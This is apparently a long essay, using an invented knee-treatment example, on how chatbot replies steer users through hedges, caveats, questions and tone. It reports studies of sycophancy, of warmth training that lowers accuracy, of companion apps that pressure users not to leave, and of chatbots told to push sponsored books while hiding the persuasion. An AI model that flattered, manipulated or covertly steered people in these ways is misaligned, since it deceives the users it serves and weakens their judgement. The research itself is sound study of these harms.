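General disclaimers are the least useful of these, because they accompany right and wrong answers alike. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that all the major platforms warn users about mistakes, but people often accept wrong answers anyway. It also cites an experiment in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. In Bovens's terms, a disclaimer gives type transparency without token transparency. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks a generic warning that an assistant may contain nudges would give the public about as much control as cookie banners do. In the knee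 reply, "Every knee is different" is a general disclaimer of this kind, though the advice to talk to the surgeon is useful.

### How much a hedge is worth

A word of uncertainty is well calibrated if answers containing it are right about as often as the word suggests. Suppose a chatbot's answers marked "likely" are right 60% of the time, and its unmarked answers 62% of the time. "Likely" is a fair description of a 60% chance, but it carries almost no information here, because hardly any decision depends on the difference between 60% and 62%. The unmarked answers are more misleading, since they sound certain and are wrong 38% of the time.

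If the unmarked answers were right 95 times in 100, the same "likely" would be useful, because a reader could check the marked answers and accept most of the others. Confidence words from a badly calibrated chatbot can be useful too. If answers marked "certain" were right 70 times in 100 and those marked "likely" 40 times, both words would overstate the chatbot's accuracy, but a reader who knew these figures would know to check the "likely" answers first.

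Finding out whether a chatbot's record justifies its hedge takes many answers and a way to mark them. By the usual statistical conventions, a researcher would need roughly 9,300 answers of each kind to reliably tell 60% accuracy from 62%, but only about 20 of each to tell 60% from 95%. The woman can see the hedge, but she has only one reply and no way to mark it. Her own recovery wouldn't settle the question either, because "could help" is true whether or not physiotherapy works for her.

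Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedging words such as "probably" consistently. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets. For each answer, they collected several more answers to the same question and had another model check whether these contradicted it. They treated the model as confident in a sentence if few of the repeat answers contradicted it. For each model and dataset, they then averaged this confidence over every sentence containing "probably" to get a value for the word.

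Within one dataset, these values predicted a model's confidence on new questions fairly well, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They transferred less well to other datasets. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned how much confidence its "probably" indicated in one subject could easily misjudge it in another. The values also lay close together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, their typical spread was only 8% of their average, so its different hedges indicated nearly the same confidence.

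Much of the apparent consistency in how models ranked their hedges across datasets came from counting the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For models like these, whether a sentence contains a hedge may be more informative than which hedge it contains.

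This is evidence about consistency, not accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Liu and Cohan told the models to answer briefly and to hedge when uncertain, so the models may hedge differently in ordinary conversation.

### What readers do with hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on how people respond to a chatbot's hedges. The researchers gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer unaided. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional assistant, which the researchers had adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the assistant's eight answers were wrong.

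For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". Earlier studies had found that models' own expressions of confidence matched their accuracy poorly. Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

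| Group | Gave the same answer as the assistant | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges reliably reduced agreement and improved accuracy compared with no hedges, but the smaller effects of impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Although the hedges carried no information, they helped because the assistant was wrong half the time, so extra doubt was usually a good idea.

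The effect of hedging on people's accuracy depends on how often the assistant is right. In an exploratory analysis, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the assistant was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the assistant was right. If the assistant had been right 90% of the time, hedging at random with the same effects would have lowered accuracy on the hedged questions by about nine percentage points.

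First-person hedges may have made people doubt the assistant as a whole. People who saw them did about as well on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), and better on both than the group that saw no hedges. They also reported less desire than that group to use the assistant again (2.91 out of 5 against 3.25). This gives companies that want customers to return a reason to make their chatbots sound sure.

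Kim and colleagues also asked people why they thought the assistant had expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 who had seen hedges, 102 thought that it had been unable to answer the question, perhaps because it had found conflicting sources. A few thought it was protecting its credibility, avoiding liability or trying to seem human. In fact, the researchers had inserted the hedges at random. Even an obvious hedge can therefore mislead people about where it came from, since most readers took it as a sign of real doubt.

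The choice of hedge also matters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a paper about the effects of models' reluctance to express uncertainty, lists how often people relied on an answer after various opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" may be partly chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be explained by chance.

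People gave different hedges very different weight, while Liu and Cohan found that a model's hedges often stand for similar levels of confidence. If both findings hold for the same chatbot, its choice of hedge could decide whether a reader accepts an answer, even when the model's confidence is about the same.

Assistants can also express uncertainty in numbers instead of words. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who again answered eight medical questions with an assistant that was wrong about four of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the words the model had been least sure of highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. Unlike the hedges in the 2024 experiment, the scores were the model's own estimates.

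People who saw highlighted words agreed with the assistant more often than those who saw nothing (73.0% against 67.4%), even though the highlighting marked doubt. Those who saw a score for each step searched the web for about 25% of the questions, against 34% in the group without scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have found the diagram informative enough that they didn't check elsewhere. Neither display improved accuracy, nor did the single score. The researchers note that models' estimates are often overconfident and that the questions were hard.

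These experiments measure answers to set questions with high rates of error, not decisions people make about their own health. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations mostly don't show those decisions either, only what users typed next.

### A caveat on one side only

A caveat can be true and still mislead. "Some people need the operation anyway" is true of physiotherapy, but volunteering this drawback makes the speaker seem to be holding nothing back. Kim and colleagues warn that bad actors could use expressions of uncertainty to make a model's output more persuasive, whether or not it is accurate. One persuasion experiment found that one-sided hedging was the best predictor of persuasion.

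Suppose that the operation and physiotherapy each help 80 people in 100, and the woman reads this invented reply:

> The operation helps about 80 in 100 people. Physiotherapy also helps about 80 in 100, though results vary and it may not work for you.

The reply attaches the warning to only one treatment, but a careful reader can see that it applies equally to both, because an operation that fails 20 people in 100 may not work for her either.

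Now suppose she asks only about physiotherapy and receives only the second sentence, which is accurate and sensibly cautious. To discover the bias, she would have to ask about the operation separately and notice that the reply contained no such warning. If one reply had covered both treatments, she could have seen the difference there.

Even when both options are in the same reply, an imbalance in caveats may be fair. If physiotherapy works less predictably than surgery, a good adviser would mention that. The original knee reply gives no success rate for physiotherapy, so she can't tell whether the caveats about it are fair. The general disclaimer makes the imbalance harder to see, because "Every knee is different" appears to cover both treatments, but the specific warnings all concern physiotherapy.

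She could ask, "What warnings would you give someone who had already decided on the operation?" If the answer lists the risk of infection and a long recovery, the chatbot left out caveats about surgery that it could have given in its first reply.

If the chain of clinics told its chatbot to mention the drawbacks of treatments it doesn't sell, the caveat is a non-transparent reflective nudge. The chatbot could also have learned the same imbalance in training, from medical writing that warns patients how much effort physiotherapy takes.

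### A chatbot that asks instead of answering

Prompts to think again are the best candidates for transparent reflective nudges. A reply that described both treatments fairly could end with "Which matters more to you, less pain by the spring or avoiding surgery?" The woman can see that the question is meant to make her consider her priorities, and she is free to ignore it. Like the driving-licence form on organ donation, it prompts a decision without suggesting which one to make.

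The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural research to policy, ran a randomised experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the United States to test whether such prompts improve decisions (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). Participants faced scenarios in which people commonly make errors. In one, they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when the library offered them a better room for free. Half had already paid $300 for the hotel, and the other half had paid a $30 deposit and still owed $270. Neither payment was refundable. The library was the better choice in both cases, but people who had paid more were more likely to keep the hotel, an error called the sunk cost fallacy.

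BIT measured each bias as the difference between the answers to two versions of a scenario. One group had no chatbot. A second could consult one called Pip, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send Pip at least one message before answering. The fourth group also had to message Pip, but this version of Pip had instructions to ask questions, such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?", instead of giving answers.

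| Effect of the bias | No chatbot | Pip gave answers | Pip asked questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost: more people kept the hotel after paying $300 | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: more taxi drivers gave up the more reliable route after one bad trip | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring: a random high number raised the median guess of daily US births | about 24,000 | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
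| Decoy: fewer people chose a cheap subscription once a poor, expensive one appeared | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

The table compares the two groups that had to use Pip with the group that had no chatbot. Pip's answers reduced three biases and tripled the fourth. In BIT's own testing of the decoy scenario, Pip could recognise the decoy, explain that it pushes people towards the expensive bundle, and still recommend the bundle as the most logical choice.

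Pip's questions did not reliably reduce any of the four biases. Among people who had paid only the small deposit, about 30% of those who discussed the problem with the questioning chatbot kept the hotel, compared with 23% of those with no chatbot. The questions had a clear effect only on the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about killing one person to save five. Many more people approve of diverting a train than of pushing a man in front of it, and the questions narrowed that gap from about 71 to 56 percentage points. BIT suggests that people noticed the similarities between the cases. But there are respectable moral reasons for treating the two cases differently, so greater consistency isn't necessarily better judgement.

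People who had to use Pip also gave up more often. Of those without a chatbot, 94% finished the experiment, compared with 70% of those who had to use the answering Pip and 65% of those who had to use the questioning one. The people who left differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculated that on the worst assumptions some of its results could shrink substantially or reverse. When everyone then faced new decoy and sunk cost problems without Pip, the groups' biases did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that using Pip had taught people to avoid these errors.

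Questions probably help only when people already know enough to answer them. Nobody can work out the number of daily births in the United States by examining their assumptions. Similarly, the woman knows whether she is afraid of surgery, but not how often physiotherapy works. A chatbot that only asked questions would leave her without the facts she came for, so questions are best asked after a fair account of both treatments.

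### The case for a Socratic assistant

Koralus wants assistants that question people because he thinks AI presents them with a dilemma. People who refuse its help may be overwhelmed by the number and difficulty of their decisions, but if they accept help from a system that frames their choices, the priorities behind those choices may no longer be their own. He regards nudging by AI as the second danger. Nudging relies on the designers' picture of how the world works, and people who see their options only through that picture get fewer chances to discover where it is wrong.

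His alternative comes from Socratic dialogue. In his example, somebody believes that knowledge is justified true belief. A questioner asks her to imagine looking at a broken watch that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time would be true and justified, but most people would deny that she knows the time. If she changes her mind about what knowledge is, the new view is hers, whether she, a philosopher or a machine asked the question.

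Koralus counts a judgement as a person's own if it is in what he calls erotetic equilibrium, meaning that the person would stand by it after considering the relevant questions. For example, a man in a hurry might be about to order fish and vegetables from a good nearby restaurant, which he would also choose after careful thought. A banner showing the most popular dishes makes him worry about missing out, so he orders one of those instead. He would probably reject that worry as a reason if he thought about it, so the banner has moved him away from a choice he would have stood by.

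BIT's results don't refute Koralus's argument, because Pip followed general instructions to ask questions, while he wants an assistant that knows which questions matter in a subject and keeps the effort low. He also cares whether people's judgements are their own, and a bad decision can still be a person's own. But the experiment is evidence against expecting questions alone to improve decisions, and an assistant that drives away a third of its users can't help those people think.

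### Questions steer too

Every question directs attention somewhere. "How soon would you like to be running again?" makes the operation more attractive, and "How would you feel about having an anaesthetic?" makes it less so, though both are reasonable questions and neither makes a claim about the treatments. Banchio's point about steering through the choice of questions also applies here.

Koralus accepts that emotionally manipulative rhetoric can take the form of a question, and writes that "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher". He compares a good assistant to a philosophy tutor, whose views influence which questions come up but who isn't trying to win the student over. The student can answer differently from the tutor and may never learn what the tutor thinks. Koralus distinguishes this from manipulation by the questioner's aim, which must be to help the other person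 reach a judgement that survives questioning.

The woman can't see a chatbot's aim. She sees the question about running, but not the one about the anaesthetic that it could have asked instead. Koralus wants users to own and control their assistants and to choose among competing ones, which would give them more reason to trust the questions. That arrangement wouldn't help someone using the clinics' chatbot, because the clinics control its instructions.

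A patient choosing between an operation and physiotherapy can test whether a chatbot's advice depends on her answers by changing them. If it asks how soon she wants to run again, she can say in one conversation that she has a race in the spring and in another that she is in no hurry. The second answer should strengthen the case for physiotherapy. If the chatbot recommends the operation just as firmly both times, her answer had no effect on its advice, though being asked may have made the decision feel more like her own.

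## Tone: warmth, agreement and emotional pressure

The invented reply about the knee opens with sympathy and ends by telling the woman that she is asking exactly the right question. Neither remark gives her any information about knees to evaluate, but they may affect how she takes the sentences in between. People probably check advice less when they feel the adviser is on their side, and the woman can form that impression from the first line, before she reaches the success rate.

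This makes tone a better candidate for an automatic nudge than framing or ordering.

"Tone" covers several habits. Warmth is language that suggests good intentions to the reader, such as sympathy, encouragement or a friendly "we". Agreement is siding with what the user believes or has done. A confident manner is writing as though there were little doubt. Emotional pressure is an appeal to guilt, affection or curiosity that pushes the user to do something. A reply can be warm without agreeing ("I'm so sorry, but I think you'd regret the operation") or agree without warmth ("Correct, have the operation").

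### What warmth does to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a model friendlier changes more than its manner. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions, all with known answers.

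| Questions | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| Average over all four | 7.4 |
| Average when the user also states a wrong belief | 11 |
| Average when the user also says that they are sad | 11.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so an extra 7.4 points is a large increase. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages and presumably describes the worse cases. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right.

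The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length left a gap of 7 points. Three of the models were also trained the same way on replies rewritten to be curt and neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so further training does not by itself make a model less accurate.

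It is less clear that warmth alone was responsible. The rewriting instructions in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) asked for "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and for replies that validate the user's feelings. A model that learns to reassure people may learn to agree with them too. The researchers also checked only 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals, so they could have missed some factual changes. When they asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it, accuracy still tended to fall, but by a smaller amount and less consistently. A clinic that tells a licensed model to be friendly is doing something closer to this.

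A woman who asks a chatbot about her knee can see the sympathy in a warm reply, but she can't tell from that one reply whether warmth training has made the model less accurate. If the training raised the model's error rate from 20% to about 27%, a researcher would need to ask each version more than 500 questions with known answers to detect the difference reliably.

### Agreement

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it by how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do.

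The study tested the models on three sets of material. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's action far more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The top comment on each post had said yes, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The Decoder describes a case in which somebody hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

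The paper's headline claim is that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than people. That figure seems to be the average of three gaps of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, the last of which had no human comparison. The rates for advice and harmful acts exclude replies that took no explicit side, which left 885 of the 3,027 advice replies for a typical model. The researchers report the same pattern when they count the excluded replies in different ways, so the tendency is probably real even if the 49% figure is imprecise.

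Three experiments then tested how agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it. They read either a reply that took their side or one that said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed either to justify their behaviour or to condemn it. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

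| Experiment | People | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to be from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are large for a single reply or a short chat. But each is the difference between a chatbot that took the user's side and one that blamed them, so the effect of the flattery can't be separated from the effect of the criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody judged whether the participants had been in the wrong, and some of those who felt more justified may have been right.

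Replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound like a close friend made no reliable difference to either rating, and people found them no more convincing than the neutral ones. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it than when they believed a person had, but it persuaded them just as much.

Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often for the agreeing chatbot as for the critical one. Each participant had encountered only one of the two, so they could not compare them. In the experiment that varied the supposed author of the advice, people who thought the adviser more objective were also more strongly affected by its agreement.

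Agreement therefore looks like a reflective influence. People who ask for an outside view treat the answer as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the adviser responds to bad plans. Suppose a frank friend would back the woman's plan 80 times in 100 if it were sound and 20 times in 100 if it weren't. If she thought the plan had an even chance of being sound, her friend's support should raise her estimate to 80%. Support from a chatbot that would back a sound plan 90 times in 100 and an unsound one 80 times should raise it only to 53%. (These numbers are invented.) She reads the same "yes, that makes sense" from both and can't see how often either would have said no.

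### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a public backlash against how much it flattered people. Users had noticed this trained behaviour without access to training records or statistics, because most of them could compare the new replies with months of earlier conversations. Somebody who first used ChatGPT that week had no earlier conversations and might have concluded that chatbots normally talk this way.

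The flattery may also have been so heavy that anybody would have noticed it, and we can't tell from the episode which explanation is right. We do have some evidence about the steadier tone that came before. Cheng and colleagues built their imagined disputes from four Reddit posts in which the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had sided with a person whom other people blamed. That version, released before the update that caused the backlash, was already telling people who had behaved badly that they hadn't.

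If a chatbot's tone never changes, a user has nothing to compare it with and won't notice that it is flattering. Using the chatbot for longer doesn't help, because each new reply reinforces her sense of what is normal. She can't rely on her own satisfaction to detect the flattery either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using the chatbot again was 13% higher. If a company trains its models on ratings like these, moderate, constant flattery is likely to survive.

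### The same opinion from a stranger

A user can produce the missing comparison herself by presenting her view once as her own and once as somebody else's. With the chatbot's memory switched off, the woman could start one conversation like this:

> I have a painful knee and my surgeon has offered to operate. I think I should have the operation and skip physiotherapy. Is that sensible?

In another conversation she would write:

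> A woman on a forum has a painful knee and her surgeon has offered to operate. She thinks she should have the operation and skip physiotherapy. Is that sensible?

A user can test whether a chatbot is trying to please her by presenting the same plan and facts twice, once as her own and once as a stranger's. She should compare the verdicts and look for warnings that appear in only one reply, ignoring differences in politeness, since it is natural to be gentler with the person one is addressing. If the chatbot supports the plan when it is hers and questions it when it is the stranger's, its support had something to do with pleasing her.

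One pair of replies is weak evidence. A chatbot that supported the plan half the time, no matter whose it was, would still support hers and question the stranger's in one test out of four. If she ran each version ten times and the chatbot supported her plan eight times and the stranger's three times, she could be fairly sure that its answer depended on whose plan it was. A chatbot that supported both equally often, half the time, would produce a gap of five or more in either direction only about 4% of the time.

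The test doesn't show which verdict is right, and the more critical one isn't automatically better. Two matching verdicts don't rule out bias, since the chatbot may favour surgery whoever asks. Asking about a stranger's opinion isn't fully neutral, because it may sound as though she doubts it, and a chatbot that tends to please users could criticise it in response. A version that mentions nobody's opinion ("Is it sensible for a patient to skip physiotherapy?") helps to check for this. None of the versions will show whether anybody deliberately gave the chatbot a habit of agreeing with users.

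Ibrahim and colleagues also added wrong beliefs to questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This raised the error rates of both the original models and the warm ones. The simplest precaution is therefore to ask for advice before saying which answer one hopes for.

### Sounding sure

A reply can sound certain without using the word "certain" if it makes flat statements and gives round, definite figures. The knee reply does this with the sentence "The operation has a strong record." Leaving out hedges has a similar effect, and participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment agreed with the assistant more when it didn't hedge.

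Cheng and colleagues' neutral replies swayed people as much as the friendly ones, so a user who distrusts gushing chatbots gains little by switching to a dry one. A dry style may even sway her more, if it strikes her as more objective and she lowers her guard. A confident manner, like agreement, gives her a premise to reason from, in this case that the claim is well established.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

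Some apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six apps, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation and never did this.

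To test whether the pressure works, the researchers designed their own companion and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five replies modelled on those from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes.

| The companion's answer | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
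| --- | --- | --- |
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that people did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In three quarters of the conversations, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43% the person was being polite, and some offered to come back later or reassured the companion. Everyone who answered the promise of "one more thing" was curious what it was. The researchers paid participants and told them when to say goodbye, so some may have thought that answering was part of the job. The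 extra time was also short, under a minute and a half even for the most effective reply.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so the effect didn't require a long relationship.

Another 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, without taking part in it, and judged it. They rated all five pressuring replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. After the possessive and needy replies, they were also much more inclined to give up the app and to warn others about it. After "before you go", they were no more inclined to do either than after the neutral reply. These readers noticed the "before you go" tactic but didn't mind it much, although De Freitas and colleagues worry that it goes unnoticed.

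Noticing the manipulation may still help. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School announced a talk by De Freitas in August 2026 with a summary saying that people who perceive a manipulative intention are less likely to stay in a chat out of curiosity. But the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group that catalogued 37 manipulative design patterns in chatbots, argues that such patterns can influence people who know they are talking to a machine. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* describes one of the group's examples, a companion app whose users choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly" when they want to leave. The second button's purpose is obvious, but pressing it may still be unpleasant.

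These replies may not be nudges. Under Hausman and Welch's condition, a nudge must not appreciably increase the burdens of choosing an option, including social sanctions, and a plea that makes leaving feel cruel increases them slightly. The companies' intentions are also unproven. They profit when people stay, and Flourish shows that a companion can say goodbye without pleading. But models learn from stories in which lovers beg each other not to go, and users write many of the characters on Character.ai, so the companies may not have intended some of the pleading.

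### Placing tone in the four types

With tone, the words are nearly always visible, and the effect on the reader often isn't. The table assumes that somebody intends the influence.

| Kind of tone | What the user can see | What one reply doesn't show | Likely type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth meant to comfort | Sympathy, and what it is for | Very little | Transparent automatic |
| Warmth meant to win trust | Sympathy | That she checks the advice less because of it | Non-transparent automatic |
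| Agreement | That the chatbot shares her view | Whether it would have shared the opposite view | Non-transparent reflective |
| Confident manner | That the reply expresses no doubt | How often such replies are right | Non-transparent reflective |
| A plea to stay | The plea, and what it is for | Whether the company wanted it | Transparent automatic |
| A promise of "one more thing" | That something is on offer | Whether there is anything worth staying for | Reflective, and transparent to some users |

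Warmth meant to win trust seemed the most likely automatic nudge at the outset, but it has the weakest evidence in the table. Cheng and colleagues found that friendliness affected trust only modestly and did not change what people concluded about their disputes. However, they tested a single reply, and someone who has chatted with the same friendly assistant every day for a year may respond differently.

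The plea to stay is automatic to the extent that people answer it out of politeness, as they would return a greeting. They still feel the urge to be polite when they recognise the plea, so it resembles the boarding music more than the smaller plate.

### Isn't warmth just good manners?

A doctor who said nothing kind to a patient in pain would be a worse doctor, and no more transparent. Fear makes people worse at weighing options, so a sentence of sympathy can help a frightened patient think if it calms her enough to read the figures properly. De Freitas and colleagues, who are critical of companion apps, cite earlier research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness because people felt heard.

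A kind sentence that leaves the advice unchanged is ordinary courtesy, and Cheng and colleagues' results on style suggest that it has little effect on people's judgement. But warmth in a chatbot doesn't always leave the advice unchanged. A friend can become kinder without knowing less about medicine, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warmer also made its answers less accurate. The damage was greater for users who said they were sad, who have the most reason to want kindness. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though nobody yet knows whether that would preserve both warmth and honesty.

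A friend's warmth is some evidence that she wishes you well, because people find it hard to stay kind to somebody they don't care about. A chatbot's warmth takes no effort and appears for everybody, so it isn't evidence of goodwill.

A user can ask the chatbot to answer again without sympathy or praise and see whether any facts or warnings change. If they do, the replies differ in more than tone. If they don't, the comforting words did no harm in that reply, but asking for a drier style may not undo whatever training did to the model's accuracy.

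## How often people notice

Most of the tests described so far ask a user to do something extra, such as presenting her plan as someone else's or counting how often each treatment comes first in fifty replies. Hardly anyone does this when choosing a hotel or a novel. To find out how many people notice an influence without such tests, researchers have to know it was present, so they usually introduce it themselves.

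### Two thousand people choose a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 US adults who regularly read e-books chose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. The software randomly marked as "sponsored" a fifth of the books each person saw, so people choosing without any steering would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

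The experiment had five groups of about 400 people. One group used an ordinary search page, which listed sponsored books first. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It suggested five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. In one of these four groups, the chatbot did nothing else to promote the sponsored book. In the other three, its system prompt contained an instruction to "strongly nudge" people towards that book. One of these three groups was warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on them. In another, the chatbot was also instructed to avoid raising suspicion.

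After choosing, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then ticked the books from their session that the assistant had seemed to favour.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Correct share of the books they ticked, if they reported bias | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
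| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The last column is the paper's main measure of noticing. A participant's score is the share of the books they ticked that really were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The average is roughly the product of the two columns before it. In the group whose chatbot had instructions to persuade, 22.3% reported bias and 80.1% of their ticks were right, which gives 17.9%. The average is low mainly because 78% reported no bias. Those who did report bias could usually identify the books the chatbot was pushing.

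The first two columns of figures give a rough minimum for undetected influence. The persuading chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book to about 41 points above chance, but only about 22 in 100 reported any bias. Even if it swayed all 22, it must also have swayed about 19 of the other 78, who reported none.

Position alone had much less effect. People who used the search page chose sponsored books no more often than chance would predict, within the margin of error. Those whose chatbot only listed sponsored books first chose them about 7 percentage points more often than chance. Very few people in either group noticed the arrangement, but it had little effect on their choices. Their low detection rates are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to notice a weak influence than of how easily people overlook a strong one.

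### What a "yes" means

Some people say they noticed bias whether or not there was any. In the search group, 11.7% said this, but only 24.4% of the books they ticked were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Most of them were probably guessing or disliked something else about the results.

It is possible to make a rough correction. Suppose that a share *d* of people truly notice the steering, and that everybody else says yes at some background rate *g*. Then

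share reporting bias = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *g*

If *g* is 10.7%, the rate in the group whose chatbot had no instructions to persuade, then *d* is about 13% for the persuading chatbot, 33% for the labelled one and 4% for the one that hid its persuasion. These estimates may be too low, because sponsored books came first in the comparison group and a few people there may have noticed. Salvi and colleagues had no group with unsteered recommendations, which would have given a proper background rate.

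The word "bias" creates an error in the other direction. In the labelled group, people had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books were labelled throughout, yet 60% said that they had noticed no bias. It is hard to believe that so many missed both the warning and the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the label without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. Perhaps some also noticed the promotion but didn't consider it biased, just as a customer may expect a shop assistant to praise the books that earn the shop money. If so, the question measures whether people judged the advice to be unfair, and the 22.3% in the unlabelled group also leaves out people who saw the chatbot pushing a book and didn't object.

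### What the "Sponsored" label did

The warning and label raised the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. The share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

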